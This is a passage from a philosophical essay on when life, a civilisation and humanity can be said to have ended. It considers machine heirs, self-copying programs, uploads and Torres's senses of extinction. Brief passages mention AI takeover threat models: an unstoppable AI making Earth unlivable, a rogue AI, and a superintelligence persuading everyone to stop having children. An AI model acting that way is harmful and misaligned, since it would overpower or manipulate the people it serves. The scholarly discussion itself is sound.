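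They illustrate this with the error threshold, the highest rate of copying errors at which selection can still preserve the fittest lineage. In cells, the threshold depends on the mutation rate and the length of the genome. In a language, it depends on how reliably people learn words and how many words there are. The same limit applies to both, although their materials have almost nothing in common.

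Kempes and Krakauer also distinguish three approaches to studying life. An *extant-centred* approach compares the organisms alive today, and a *history-centred* approach traces the path from Earth's first organisms to the present ones. They take a *principle-centred* approach, looking for what all possible forms of life would have in common. Mariscal and Doolittle's definition is history-centred, since it refers only to descent. Kempes and Krakauer think life is more like wings, which birds and bats evolved separately, than like a feature that all organisms inherited from one ancestor.

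This leads them to separate the first occurrence of life from its other origins. Life first occurred in chemistry, but they argue that it has since arisen again in human culture, in economic and legal institutions, and in software that reproduces. Culture needs living people, but they see no reason why one form of life could not run on another, just as a transistor computes, and so do a computer made of transistors and a network of computers. A line of descent can even pass through something lifeless. Their example is human society producing electronic devices, which later hosted computer viruses.

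On this view, life ends only when no instance of it remains at any level or in any material. It can also begin again, and the new life would not need any connection to the old. Similarly, the ability to perform EQU disappeared from some Avida populations and later evolved from different code.

The theory is hard to apply, however, because nobody has worked out which principles distinguish living things from nonliving ones. Kempes and Krakauer leave that to future research, and do not know whether the boundary will be sharp or blurred. They also concede that a very general concept may be uninformative about the things it covers. Someone who feared for life on Earth would not be reassured to hear that a legal system or a computer virus had survived. But this objection applies to their list of living things, not to the idea that life is a kind. Hermida also thinks life is a kind, but in 2016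 she defined it much more narrowly, as a self-maintaining process based on metabolism.

### What makes something a descendant of Life

A new origin of life is harder to distinguish from an old lineage when people have built the place where it begins. Kempes and Krakauer remark that life created in a computer or a laboratory would have a causal link to LUCA, because humans would have set up the materials. They credit the point to the physicist Sara Walker, who also thinks that technology belongs to life's lineage. The distinction in the title of her 2019 essay with Michael Lachmann, *Life ≠ alive*, is important here because a tool could belong to the lineage without being alive. If Walker is right, the lineage could continue in machines after the last cell had died.

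But a causal link to LUCA does not show that Life has survived. Bridges have such a link, as do chalk cliffs, which consist largely of the shells of tiny sea organisms, and most of the oxygen in the air. If only these things remained after a global catastrophe, Life would have ended.

Kempes and Krakauer can explain that the bridge is not alive because its design came from outside it, as a pyramid's does. Walker could then accept that the bridge belongs to life's lineage but add that lifeless members cannot keep the lineage alive. A stuffed thylacine still counts as a thylacine, yet the species is extinct. This is a fair answer about bridges, but it does not make a causal link a reliable test of descent. Suppose that beavers dammed a stream and a new form of life arose from chemicals in their pond. The beavers would have caused the new life, but they would not be its ancestors.

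*Shared matter* is no better as a test, because a timber bridge contains matter from living trees and coal contains matter from ancient forests. Hermida's test is stricter. It requires the process of living to pass from cell to cell without a break, which excludes bridges, coal and the creatures in the pond. It also seems to exclude viruses, which are not cells, though in her later paper she leaves their status open. But the test makes one kind of structure, the cell, essential. If people replaced their cells with artificial parts, a little in each generation, their descendants would stop being part of Life when the last cell was replaced, even though the line of descent was unbroken. Someone who thinks life does not depend on its material would find that arbitrary.

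*Reproduction* handles the gradual case better, since each generation still has parents. It also shows that a line of machines would break from Life at the first machine. An AI system that built another like itself might be reproducing, but the engineers who built the first one were not, just as a watchmaker does not reproduce by making a watch.

The remaining candidate is *inherited information*. The bacteria that the Venter team made in 2010 inherited their genes through a computer file, so information can pass through a lifeless medium and still connect two generations. A bridge also contains information from its designers, but it does not use it to repair itself or produce another bridge. Organisms use what they inherit to maintain themselves or reproduce, so we could require the same of any descendant, which would exclude the bridge.

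Even this test is too broad for deciding what belongs to Life. A medical student who learns from her professor how to stay healthy, and may one day teach others, belongs to his intellectual lineage but to her parents' biological one. People have always belonged to both kinds of lineage, so we have rarely had to say which one must persist for Life to continue. But machines could inherit a great deal from human culture without inheriting anything from human biology.

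| | Causal link to LUCA | Unbroken chain of cells | Inherits information that it uses to maintain or copy itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| A newly divided bacterium | Yes | Yes | Yes, through its genes |
| A bridge | Yes | No | No |
| The artificial heirs | Yes | No | Yes, through human culture |
| The unrelated programs | Yes, through the computers | No | Not from any organism |

The causal link is the only test that all four pass, which is a good reason not to rely on it. The other tests exclude the unrelated programs but give different results for the artificial heirs, because the heirs continue a cultural lineage but not a biological one.

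### Families of life that spread

Hermida notes that Earth will probably become uninhabitable in about a billion years as the Sun changes, and a large enough impact could sterilise it sooner. One controversial hypothesis is that asteroids have already wiped out an earlier family of organisms and that ours arose afterwards. If so, life as a kind has ended on Earth once and begun again.

Hermida argues that natural selection acts on whole families of life, each consisting of all the descendants of one origin. Selection requires a population whose members differ in heritable ways that affect their success. Families with separate origins would almost certainly differ, at least in their chemistry and genetic codes, and some differences would make extinction less likely. For example, one family might include microbes that could survive a journey through space.

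The third requirement is harder to meet. Such a family includes all its descendants, so anything it produces makes the family larger and does not count as its offspring. The philosopher Samir Okasha concludes that it makes no sense to speak of selection among such families.

Doolittle's solution is to do without reproduction. He imagines things that never reproduce and go extinct at random. If nothing can protect them, the last survivors were lucky. But if one happens to acquire a trait that delays extinction, it will probably last longer and so have more time to acquire another. When only a few are left, they will probably be ones that have accumulated such traits.

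Hermida instead looks for something close to reproduction, and finds it in travel between planets. People who settled on Mars would have to take plants, food and microbes with them, a small sample of life on Earth. Under weaker gravity and a different atmosphere, that sample would evolve in its own direction, and it could survive the death of everything on Earth. Earth's biosphere would have produced another biosphere, and the lineage as a whole would have spread. Life could also spread this way without human settlers. Space probes may already have carried microbes to Mars by accident, and rocks travel between the two planets, as the Stanford Encyclopedia points out, so any organisms found there might be related to us.

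It is debatable whether this counts as natural selection. Peter Godfrey-Smith thinks survival without reproduction is not enough for a significant Darwinian process. In *Does Gaia Need to Be Darwinized?*, Arthur and Wilkinson (2026) criticise Doolittle's work on the Gaia hypothesis, the idea that living things help keep the planet habitable, though they think it clarifies what a fuller theory would need. The debate matters to Hermida because Reydon had objected that no scientific theory treats Life as an individual, and she offers selection among families as the missing theory.

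Hermida's claim about extinction does not depend on the outcome. If a family lived on three planets and each had an independent 10% chance of becoming sterile in some period, the chance of losing all three would be 0.1%. In practice the risks would not be fully independent. She expects families to occupy clusters of planets, mostly around a single star, and all the planets in a cluster depend on that star. A settlement on Mars would protect Life against an asteroid that hit Earth, but not against the death of the Sun.

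Hermida predicts that, over time, fewer families will occupy more of the universe's habitable planets. But if descent requires cells, intelligent machines that settled other solar systems would not keep Life from going extinct unless they took organisms along. The machines could carry organisms without being part of Life themselves, since, as Hermida observes, the organisms that travel need not be the ones that make the journey possible.

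### The unrelated programs

If Life is a historical individual, it ended when the last microbe died, before the unrelated programs arose. The programs cannot continue it because they do not descend from any organism and did not join Life while it existed.

The programs have a separate origin, though a less independent one than that of microbes on a distant planet. Kempes and Krakauer's remark about the causal link might seem to count against this, because people built the computers. The computers are also more than a habitat like a beaver pond, since they supply the instruction that copies a byte, which the programs need every time they reproduce. The programs therefore resemble viruses, which rely on the machinery of a host cell, except that here the host is a machine and its makers are dead. But using someone's machinery does not make you their descendant, just as a virus that infects a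 person does not become human. The programs do not inherit the machinery either, since no program builds a computer for its offspring.

It is harder to say whether life of a new kind has begun. Mariscal and Doolittle would regard this as a choice about which similarities to Life we find interesting, with no further fact to discover. By Hermida's 2016 definition, the planet is dead because the programs do not metabolise. Kempes and Krakauer list evolutionary simulations among the new types of life that computers might support, though they call them a rather rudimentary example. The programs store information that helps them survive, mostly about how to copy themselves and compete with their neighbours. But they are not very autonomous, because they depend on a machine and a power supply they do nothing to maintain. If life comes in degrees, they are alive only to a small degree.

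So Life, the family, has ended by any reasonable test of descent. If the programs are alive, life as a kind ended on Earth and later began again, but nothing that happened later could change the fact that the planet had no living things in between.

### The artificial heirs

In the case of the artificial heirs, only humans die out. Humanity is one species among millions, and the forests and microbes remain, so Life continues whatever the heirs are. The case tests the end of life only if we suppose that every other organism dies too.

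In that harsher version, Life ends with the last organism if being part of Life requires cells or biological reproduction. The heirs would have learned from human books, science and art, but they would descend from humans only in the sense that students descend from their teachers. They would be a product of Life, perhaps its most remarkable one, but not part of it.

A diagram in Kempes and Krakauer's paper shows AI as a possible non-living descendant that branches off from biology and then follows the principles of engineering, but elsewhere they suggest that autonomous AI could be a new type of life. By their definition, whether machines that outlasted biological life were themselves alive should depend on how they behaved. A society of machines that maintained itself and kept learning what it needed to survive would be a good candidate, while machines that ran on leftover power until it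 failed would not. Consciousness would make no difference, because the definition does not mention experience.

If the heirs did count as alive, life in general would never have stopped, since they were already running when the last organism died. Kempes and Krakauer regard human culture as a form of life that runs on people. On their view, if the heirs took over that culture, the same living thing would have moved to new hosts.

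Machines could also become part of Life before the organisms died. Kempes and Krakauer suggest that people and computers might come to depend on each other so completely that the two together would count as a living system, like species that cannot survive apart. If Life itself began as a merger, as Bowman and colleagues propose, it could presumably absorb machines in the same way. The machines could then outlive the organisms only if they stopped depending on them. Life would still end with the death of the last cell under Hermida's test, but anyone who accepted the merger could say that Life had continued without cells.

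## When a civilisation has ended

A civilisation here means the institutions, practices and knowledge that each generation of a large society hands to the next. The artificial heirs would inherit much of human culture but no human genes. That is a poor basis for belonging to Life, but it may be enough to continue a civilisation, since people have always passed on civilisations by teaching as well as by having children. When a civilisation ends does not depend on whether culture is also a form of life, as Kempes and Krakauer believe.

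People talk about the end of a civilisation in at least four situations. A society may collapse, losing its institutions and much of its size. Its people may forget or abandon their tradition. They may all die. Or a different population may carry on the culture, in which case it is doubtful that the civilisation has ended.

### Collapse, forgetting, death and replacement

Joseph Tainter defines collapse as a rapid and significant loss of a society's established complexity, which includes its social ranks, specialised jobs and central control (Roman 2023, *Theories and Models*). UBC's *What is societal collapse and why does it matter?* points out that the break-up of the colonial empires in the mid-twentieth century would count as a collapse by this kind of definition, although most people would celebrate it. It proposes instead that a society collapses when it can no longer collectively meet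 its population's basic needs. A civilisation could survive either kind of collapse, because people can go on speaking the same language and worshipping the same gods even when their state falls apart or their harvests fail for years.

The Maya survived the collapse of their Classic civilisation. *Introducing Collapse* criticises a news story for dating the collapse to around AD 900 and suggesting that the Maya had disappeared, when the researchers whose work it reported had described a complex process lasting two centuries. Live Science's *Genomes from ancient Maya people reveal collapse of population and civilization* describes a study of seven people from Copán, in what is now Honduras, which found that the population shrank dramatically about 1,200 years ago but did not die out. *Ancient genomes reveal insights into ritual life at Chichén Itzá* reports that the DNA of people from another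 Maya city clusters with that of present-day Maya.

Genes show only that the Maya had descendants. The millions of people who still speak Mayan languages are better evidence that the tradition survived. The Classic political order ended, but Maya civilisation arguably continued in a changed form. It suffered a different kind of loss after the Spanish conquest, when the Maya lost the ability to read their own hieroglyphs. Scholars deciphered them in the twentieth century with help from the living languages.

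A tradition can disappear without anyone dying. Zhang and Mace (2021), in *Cultural extinction in evolutionary perspective*, report that in one part of the Himalayas burial rites and everyday objects changed markedly over about two thousand years, although the local population continued with little mixing. They also cite an estimate that 10% of clans among farmers in New Guinea went extinct every 25 years. A group defeated in war may cease to exist while its surviving members join the winners.

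A tradition can be lost without conquest if people do not maintain it. *Use it or lose it* modelled the idea that Neanderthals lit their campfires from wildfires, and found that the practice was lost more often than it was kept. Fading memory was a critical part of the explanation.

Sometimes the people themselves disappear. In what is now Malawi, incoming farmers and herders almost completely replaced the earlier foragers. A culture can also gain people who have no ancestral connection to it. The Comanche of North America took captives as slaves, and according to Zhang and Mace, the captives and their children became Comanche within a generation or two. If a people took in enough outsiders, its culture could outlive every descendant of its founders.

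### What carries a civilisation

A civilisation might persist through its institutions, its practices, its records, and people who understand all of these as their own. People understand a tradition as their own when they use it to decide what to do, teach it to others, and change it when they think it is wrong. A historian may know more about Roman law than most Romans did, but she doesn't use it to settle disputes with her neighbours.

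Hebrew shows how much such people can preserve. Darwin wrote in 1871, in a passage that Zhang and Mace quote, that an extinct language, like an extinct species, never reappears. By then Hebrew had not been an everyday spoken language for well over a thousand years. In 1882 Eliezer Ben-Yehuda and his wife had a son in Jerusalem and raised him to speak only Hebrew. Other families and schools followed, and millions of people now speak it as their first language.

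Darwin could have answered that Hebrew was never really extinct. Jews had continued to pray, study and write in it while speaking other languages at home. The revival restored only everyday speech, to a community that had kept its Hebrew texts and could read them. Modern Hebrew also differs from the ancient language, partly because its early speakers had grown up with Yiddish and other European languages. Some linguists therefore call it a hybrid, and critics of de-extinction say much the same of a mammoth grown from an elephant's egg.

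Clerks in the palaces of Bronze Age Greece and Crete wrote Linear B on clay tablets until about 1200 BC, when the palaces fell and people stopped using the script. Nobody could read the tablets until 1952, when Michael Ventris showed that their language was an early form of Greek. The same approach long failed with Linear A, an older script from Crete, because no known language seemed to fit it.

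In *On the survival of humanity*, the philosopher Johann Frick (2017) imagines the opposite case, in which there are people but no records. Each generation of humans dies and vanishes without trace before the next is born, so nobody knows that there were earlier humans. As Frick says, the human species survives in this scenario, but we lose much of what we mean by "humanity", including our sense of history and the relationship between parents and children. Each generation might invent a language and found a city, but its civilisation would end when its last member died.

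| Case | Institutions | Practices | Records | People who understand them as their own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya after the Classic collapse | Many lost | Many continued | Some survived | Yes |
| Hebrew before its revival | Religious ones continued | Prayer and study, but not everyday speech | Yes | Yes |
| Linear B before 1952 | Lost | Writing lost | Yes | No |
| Frick's generations | None outlasts a generation | None outlasts a generation | None | Only within each generation |

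These cases suggest that a civilisation needs people who treat it as theirs, and that those people can rebuild it even after losing much else. They do not need written records, since societies without writing have kept up elaborate traditions for centuries.

### Records that nobody can read

Records can preserve information even when no one can read them, but recovering it takes a reader, roughly as a genome needs an egg to develop into an organism. Ventris could work out what the clerks had written in Linear B because the information was still in the clay. He also needed Greek, and if every trace of that language had vanished with the palaces, the tablets might have been permanently unreadable.

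Written records are also less complete than genomes. The Linear B tablets are mostly lists of things like sheep, oil and workers. We can learn something from them about how the palaces managed their stores, but very little about how parents brought up their children or what people found funny. Someone who understood every tablet still couldn't restart the society that produced them. Modern archives are far richer, with films, recordings and billions of private messages, but they too leave out much of what people learn by practising alongside someone who already knows how.

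So unread records preserve information about a civilisation, and perhaps the chance of restoring parts of it, but the civilisation itself has ended. This is the same conclusion as in the archive case.

### Why culture changes its bearers so easily

Strimling and colleagues, quoted in *Demographic estimates from the Palaeolithic–Mesolithic boundary in Scandinavia*, point out that people acquire their genetic information only once but can abandon cultural information and acquire it again. A captive could become Comanche, but an adult wolf cannot become a dire wolf by learning to behave like one.

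This avoids several problems raised by the emulated mammoths. Piotrowska's overlap condition requires offspring to contain material from their parents, but teaching requires no such transfer. A gap in biological descent does not matter either. It therefore seems possible for a civilisation to pass to another species or to machines, even if they could never belong to *Homo sapiens*.

The same feature makes a civilisation easier to lose. An animal cannot leave its species, but a whole population can give up its language in a few generations by speaking another one to its children. Zhang and Mace report about 6,000 languages today, down from an estimated 12,000 to 20,000 before farming spread. Linguists predict that 90% of today's languages will be extinct or moribund by the end of this century. Most will disappear because their speakers' children grow up speaking another language.

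### Heirs or curators

Whether the artificial heirs continue human civilisation depends on what they do with it. If they work on open problems in physics, write novels in reply to older novels, repeal laws they think unjust for reasons they first found in human philosophy, and teach the tradition to others, it would be hard to deny that they are continuing it. If they keep every library in perfect order and can answer any question about its contents, but nothing in the libraries affects how they live, they only have an archive, as modern scholars do with Linear B.

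How the heirs acquired the civilisation also matters. If they had worked alongside people for decades, in the same laboratories and courts, they would resemble the captives' children among the Comanche. If a timer switched them on a century after the last human died, with only the archive to learn from, they would be more like Ventris. They might still adopt what they found, but for that century the civilisation would have existed only as records.

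Someone could object that a machine with no experiences understands nothing, however well it behaves. If so, only the conscious heirs continue the civilisation. But if understanding is the ability to use and extend what one has learned, both versions of the heirs can have it. This second reading fits better with how we judge understanding in practice, since a school finds out whether its pupils understand algebra by giving them problems to solve. It also implies that a civilisation could continue in a world where nobody enjoyed or suffered anything, so its survival would not guarantee that anything good had survived.

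Another objection is that human civilisation has to be a civilisation of humans. In *‘Humanity’*, the philosopher Elizabeth Finneron-Burns defines humanity as requiring human bodies, but someone could accept her definition and still think that a civilisation had outlived humanity. Courts in medieval Europe applied Roman law centuries after the western empire had fallen, and it was still Roman law. "Human" could likewise describe a civilisation's origin rather than its present members.

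The heirs might also continue some human traditions and not others. Machines that learned mostly from text would know English and Chinese well but know little or nothing of languages that nobody had written down. Many civilisations could therefore end even if human civilisation as a whole did not.

### A plan for making heirs

In *Ways of Addressing Human Extinction*, Lavazza and Vilaça (2024) discuss their proposal that people could deliberately prepare heirs. They imagine Earth becoming completely uninhabitable for carbon-based life. Before that happened, people would build silicon successors with the widest possible knowledge and typically human behaviour. These would not be uploads, which Lavazza and Vilaça consider difficult to make.

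Lavazza and Vilaça think the successors would be valuable as a means to something else even if they had no experiences. They would be "active witnesses" to the valuable things people had done. They might also find a way to make machines conscious, or reproduce the natural processes that led to conscious life on Earth.

The second role is more convincing than the first. A witness is useful in court because somebody listens to her. If no conscious being ever consulted the successors, it is unclear what their testimony would add to a well-made archive. Machines that eventually brought conscious life back would be doing something clearly important, but as a means to the next civilisation, where most of the value would lie.

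*AI Successors Worth Creating?*, a commentary on the proposal, describes it as an insurance policy and considers whether the effort would be better spent on avoiding extinction. It grants that planning for the worst is reasonable because nobody can be certain of avoiding extinction. But the plan might fail if a rogue AI caused the extinction, since that AI could interfere with the successors. A friendly AI strong enough to protect them could presumably also have protected humanity. The commentary also questions whether achievements have much value when nobody is conscious of them, and how many of us would want extra years of life as something like a sleepwalker, even if we finished an ambitious novel that no conscious being would ever read.

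Someone would also have to choose which human dispositions to pass on. Lavazza and Vilaça want successors without some of our selfish and aggressive tendencies, and expect people to disagree about the selection. They suggest that machine learning could make the choice less controversial. This seems optimistic, because the system would have to learn from somebody's judgements, and people would then argue about whose. They also cite a study by Mei and colleagues in which ChatGPT-4 behaved much like randomly sampled people on a personality questionnaire and in tests of traits such as trust, fairness and cooperation. The study is some evidence that machines can acquire human dispositions, but we can infer little from it about whether a society of them could keep a legal system or a science going for a thousand years.

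Critics have sometimes read the proposal as a call to replace humanity. The philosopher Émile Torres associated it with "digital eugenics". In *Between Human Extinction and the Extinction of Good Arguments*, Vilaça (2026) replies that the proposal applies only when extinction is imminent and irreversible, and that he and Lavazza do not advocate extinction or replacement. The proposal is much easier to defend if it is limited to such cases, because the alternative is leaving nothing behind.

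### Debts to the dead

People might owe it to earlier generations to continue their civilisation if they could. Kaczmarek and Beard (2019) argue in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* that human extinction would be wrong even if everyone alive agreed to it, because it would wrong the dead. Many of our forebears gave up their lives, health or livelihoods for posterity, and extinction would make those sacrifices less worthwhile.

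Kaczmarek and Beard's *Do We Owe the Past a Future?* uses a liver transplant as its main example. Michael gives part of his liver to Jeff, a stranger, which shortens Michael's own life by ten years. Jeff then drinks heavily and dies four months later. Most people feel that Jeff has wronged Michael, although Jeff never promised him anything. The paper's general principle is that if someone makes a great sacrifice that duty did not require, reasonably judging that it will let another person achieve a greater good, then failing to promote that good wrongs the person who made the sacrifice.

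Finneron-Burns objects in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness* (2021) that betraying someone's trust requires a prior agreement, which we cannot have with the dead. On her view, if a woman gives her neighbours a million dollars, hoping they will start a college fund for their children, they do not betray her by renovating their kitchen. Kaczmarek and Beard reply that the neighbours do betray her trust but may be justified, since giving up the kitchen might be too much to ask. They think a benefactor trusts people to respond to moral reasons, not simply to carry out her wishes. The duty has limits, because nobody can oblige others to sacrifice more than she did herself.

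She also argued that their case relies on the unsupported assumption that bringing people into existence with good lives benefits them. Kaczmarek and Beard answer that we are grateful to people who helped prevent nuclear war, such as the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov, even though many of us would never have been born if war had broken out. This gratitude supports the idea that existence can be good for us, but they still need the principle about sacrifice to show that we owe Petrov more descendants.

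The principle is plausible when the benefactor and the beneficiary are as close as Michael and Jeff. It is less plausible for people who died long ago, many of whom made sacrifices for their own children or for causes we now reject. Kaczmarek and Beard could reply that we owe the dead good results rather than obedience, but then the duty is less about continuing their civilisation in particular, since a generation that abandoned every inherited custom and used its freedom well might satisfy it.

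### Projects left unfinished

Knutzen's *Unfinished Business* (2023) gives a different reason for continuing, despite the similar name. Knutzen develops the philosopher Jonathan Bennett's remark that it would be a shame if the human story stopped soon, because it includes unfinished long-term endeavours. He does not rely on duties to the past, which he is sceptical of.

Knutzen distinguishes *perpetuation-value*, the value of keeping something going, from *progress-value*, the value of getting closer to a worthwhile goal. Science aims at a systematic understanding of nature, so humanity can make progress towards it. Art, he assumes, has no such goal, so it can continue but not be completed. He compares science to a relay race lasting several lifetimes, in which the early runners share in the victory although they don't live to see it. The value he has in mind is the meaningfulness of the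 whole enterprise, which need not make anybody better off.

Knutzen himself raises the worry that cultural progress might be pointless if it benefits nobody. He compares it to a long chain of people holding lights in a pattern that would be beautiful from space, although nobody will ever see it and the participants gain nothing, which seems pointless. He replies that projects like science aim at real goods, and that people can identify with them and find meaning in taking part. This is a reasonable answer for human scientists. But if unconscious machines completed physics after the last human died, nobody would be left to identify with the project or find meaning in it, and the comparison with the lights would be much harder to reject.

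In *Meaningful Lives and Meaningful Futures*, Masny thinks Knutzen's account is too narrow. If meaning for a civilisation is like meaning in a person's life, open-ended projects such as art and justice should count too. Most countries have outlawed slavery, for example, but keeping it outlawed takes continued effort. Even if humanity had never attempted anything worthwhile, it would have a reason to begin, just as a person with an empty life does. If Masny is right, we have more reasons to continue, but fewer of them depend on what earlier generations started.

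### Whether machines could discharge the duty

None of these arguments was made with machines in mind. Knutzen writes of later human beings taking over from earlier ones, and Kaczmarek and Beard write of future people. But some of their reasons do not require the successor to be human.

If present people have a duty to the dead who benefited them to produce good results, they could fulfil part of it by building heirs, as an executor can carry out a dead person's plans. Conscious heirs with good lives would be among the beneficiaries of past sacrifices, and if they were moral agents, they might owe something to the dead themselves. Unconscious heirs would not have lives that were good for them. Kaczmarek and Beard treat worthwhileness as a matter of degree, so on their view unconscious heirs might still make past sacrifices slightly more worthwhile, for instance by restoring conscious life.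 But they would be a poor substitute for people.

Even conscious heirs might not fulfil what humans owed past generations if humans had carelessly let themselves die out. Suppose Jeff drinks, drives into a tree and dies, and surgeons give his healthy liver to a stranger who lives for another thirty years. Michael's sacrifice has done a lot of good, but he could still reasonably resent what Jeff did with it. Heirs could likewise make the sacrifices of past generations worthwhile without excusing the generation that squandered them.

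Knutzen's argument allows machines a larger role, at least in projects with a definite end. If robots laid the last stone of the Sagrada Família, the Barcelona church that people have been building for more than 140 years, the building would be finished. A proof begun by human mathematicians would also be complete if a machine supplied the last step. But if the goal of science is for someone to understand nature, and understanding requires experience, unconscious machines could write down the final theory without achieving that goal. A finished church also still needs worshippers, and robots could continue the worship only if they had their own reason to take part.

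## When humanity has ended if its successors are not biological

Robots that finished the Sagrada Família would be outsiders completing a human project, but emulations of its builders might remember working on it. This makes it harder to say whether humanity would be extinct if no biological humans remained but emulations of them kept operating, a question that Critch and Krueger set aside.

Critch and Krueger worry mainly about AI that nobody could stop and that would make the Earth unlivable for humans. But they note that people could also die out in some sense willingly, while they still had the power to prevent it. They suggest that readers who care about the difference may sometimes need to read "human extinction" as "involuntary human extinction". If everyone chose to upload, the last biological human might die on a planet where people could still have lived. This would be voluntary,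 though it might not count as extinction.

### Torres's senses of extinction

In *AI and the threat of "human extinction"*, Torres (2023) counts at least six kinds of human extinction and defines three. *Terminal* extinction means that *Homo sapiens* disappears forever. *Final* extinction means that it also leaves no successors. Delord used "final" for the loss of information, so "extinction without successors" is a clearer name. *Normative* extinction means that humans have successors that lack something they ought to have, such as consciousness.

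Torres's other terms are demographic extinction, which need not be permanent; phyletic extinction; and premature extinction, in which humanity ends too soon, for instance before achieving something important. Four of the six terms matter most for the uploads.

| Scenario | Demographic | Terminal | Without successors | Normative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone dies, and a century later machines grow children from stored genomes | Yes | No | No | No |
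| An asteroid kills everyone, and nothing takes our place | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Conscious, genetically modified "posthumans" outlive the last *Homo sapiens* | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Machines without consciousness outlive the last *Homo sapiens* | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

Torres counts anything that comes after us as a successor. If a badly designed AI killed everyone and then did nothing but make paperclips, it would be humanity's successor. Extinction without successors is therefore easy to avoid, and most of the AI futures people fear would be normative extinctions.

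Mantella (2026), in *La dictadura del futuro*, uses "normative extinction" more broadly, for the loss of whatever properties we think matter, even if the species survives. His example is the 1968 film *Planet of the Apes*, in which humans still exist but "humanity" is gone. Torres's usage has varied too. In a comment on Daily Nous' *What Do Philosophers Think About Human Extinction?*, Torres makes leaving no successors a condition of terminal extinction.

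Terminal extinction is hard to date because it means that a species is gone forever. Emulations that had kept human genomes might be able to grow biological children at any time, so when the last biological human died, nobody could be sure that the species was gone for good. But that opportunity might not last. Critch and Krueger point out that people need a narrow range of temperatures, air pressures and foods, whereas machines can already work under the ocean and in space. Emulations would have little practical reason to keep the air breathable once no biological humans were left.

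In Torres's terms, the uploads case is terminal extinction with successors, provided the species never returns. This does not settle Critch and Krueger's question, because an emulation might be the same person as the human whose brain it reproduces. If that were true of every emulation, the species would have disappeared, but no successor would have replaced anyone.

### Going extinct and being extinct

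In a later paper, *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, Torres (2025) separates the process of going extinct from the state of being extinct. This is roughly the difference between dying and being dead. Someone may fear a painful death without minding the thought of no longer existing, or may mind both.

People who hold what Torres calls *equivalence views* think extinction is bad only if the process of going extinct is bad, because it makes people suffer or cuts their lives short. People who hold *further-loss views* think being extinct can also be bad, because of what will never happen once humanity has gone. Torres imagines a superintelligence that persuades everyone, by good arguments and without coercion, to have no children, so that the species disappears over about 120 years. Torres, who holds an equivalence view with some qualifications, thinks nothing about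 this would be bad, but further-loss theorists would still call it a tragedy.

Uploading complicates both the equivalence view and the further-loss view. Suppose that a machine destroys each person's brain while scanning it, then starts the emulation. If people survive this, extinction is no worse for them than a general anaesthetic. If they do not, billions of people die, even if every emulation reports that the procedure went well. An equivalence theorist therefore cannot judge the process without a view about personal identity. A further-loss theorist must also decide whether humanity is extinct afterwards.

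On Torres's minimal definition, human extinction has occurred if there were tokens of the type "humanity" at one time and none at a later time. This leaves open what the type is. It also assumes that humanity is a type, which Hull would have denied. His followers, who regard organisms as parts of their species, could say that humanity is extinct when it has no living parts. But they would still have to decide whether an emulation could be a living part of humanity.

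### Four meanings of "humanity"

"Humanity" can mean all the members of our species, the dictionary sense Finneron-Burns starts from. It can also mean a set of capacities and achievements, such as reason, art and science, no matter who has them. If Hull is right about species, it can mean a lineage that people belong to by descent. Finneron-Burns defends a fourth meaning, in which humanity consists of human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing.

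She argues for it with four imagined cases. In the first, a catastrophe leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can feed themselves and have children but cannot rebuild the population. In the second, a virus destroys everyone's ability to reason, so nobody can make art or scientific discoveries or use complex language. In the third, everyone lives a wretched life, perhaps because of a ruined climate or a totalitarian world government. Members of *Homo sapiens* survive in all three of these cases, but she thinks humanity is over, or at least that people who fear extinction would be just as troubled.

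This suggests that people care about the capacities. But in Finneron-Burns's fourth case, humans have uploaded their minds to machines that reason, make discoveries, experience emotions and perhaps flourish. If only the capacities mattered, humanity would continue in that world even though it contained no human beings. Some philosophers accept this, and Bostrom and Ord both use "humanity" broadly enough to include non-biological successors. Finneron-Burns thinks many people would object that human beings should be the ones who reason and flourish, so she adds bodies to the definition.

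| Case | Members of the species | Capacities | Lineage | Bodies with reason, culture and flourishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The last two survivors | Continues | Doubtful | Continues | Ended |
| The virus | Continues | Ended | Continues | Ended |
| Universal misery | Continues | Ended, if flourishing is required | Continues | Ended |
| The uploads | Ended | Continues, if they have minds | Disputed | Ended |

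The first three cases show that the survival of the species would not satisfy most people, but they do not show that humanity has ended. A hospital without medicines has lost most of its value, but it is still a hospital. Finneron-Burns finds it unclear in Frick's work whether flourishing is part of what humanity is or only part of what makes it valuable. Her own definition treats flourishing as part of what humanity is, which has an implausible consequence in the case of universal misery. If a tyranny made everyone wretched in 2100 and a revolution freed them in 2150, humanity would have gone extinct and come back, even though the same people might have been alive throughout.

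The case of her last two survivors is easier to describe with the biological term "functionally extinct". Torres cites estimates that a human population needs between 150 and 40,000 people to remain genetically viable, so with only one couple left, humanity would be functionally extinct, as the Pinta Island tortoise was while Lonesome George was alive. This description explains why the couple's survival would be little comfort, and it avoids the awkward claim that two people can discuss the end of humanity after it has happened.

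The virus is Finneron-Burns's strongest example, and it resembles the suggestion in *Extinct and Alive* that a kind of organism can be extinct while individuals remain. One might object that people with severe cognitive disabilities are human too. She can answer that her definition applies to humanity as a whole and does not require that every person can reason. Still, if the virus wore off after two generations, it would be more natural to say that humanity had recovered from a disaster than that it had been extinct for fifty years.

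### Why bodies would matter

Finneron-Burns accepts that anyone who includes bodies in the definition of humanity must explain why bodies are important. The definition alone does not show why we should care about humanity in that sense. Her explanation draws on Bernard Williams's view that something can matter to us without mattering to the universe. On her account, we feel kinship with our own kind, so it matters to us that humans are the ones who reason and make art.

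The appeal to kinship is a better reason to exclude the artificial heirs than to exclude the uploads. A widow might feel far more kinship with an emulation of her husband that remembered their wedding than with a human stranger. If kinship settles who belongs to humanity, there is a strong case for including the emulation. Finneron-Burns could reply that she means kinship with a species, not with particular people. But she would then have to explain why that feeling should decide who belongs, when the widow's feeling favours including the emulation.

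Finneron-Burns imagines uploads with the apparent advantages of long lives, no physical pain and more time for games. Someone might argue that bodily life matters because courage and care for the sick make sense only among creatures that can be hurt. That would be a reason to value vulnerable bodies, but it would not count against every upload, because an emulation could include a simulated body that felt pain and aged. Harnad would answer that nothing in the simulation was actually ill. But if the emulation was conscious, its pain would be as real as ours, even if its injuries were simulated.

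### Whether each person survives

Finneron-Burns follows Bostrom in defining a successful upload as one that preserves a person's memories, skills, values and consciousness. Such an upload may still not preserve the person, because a scan that leaves the original unharmed seems to produce someone else.

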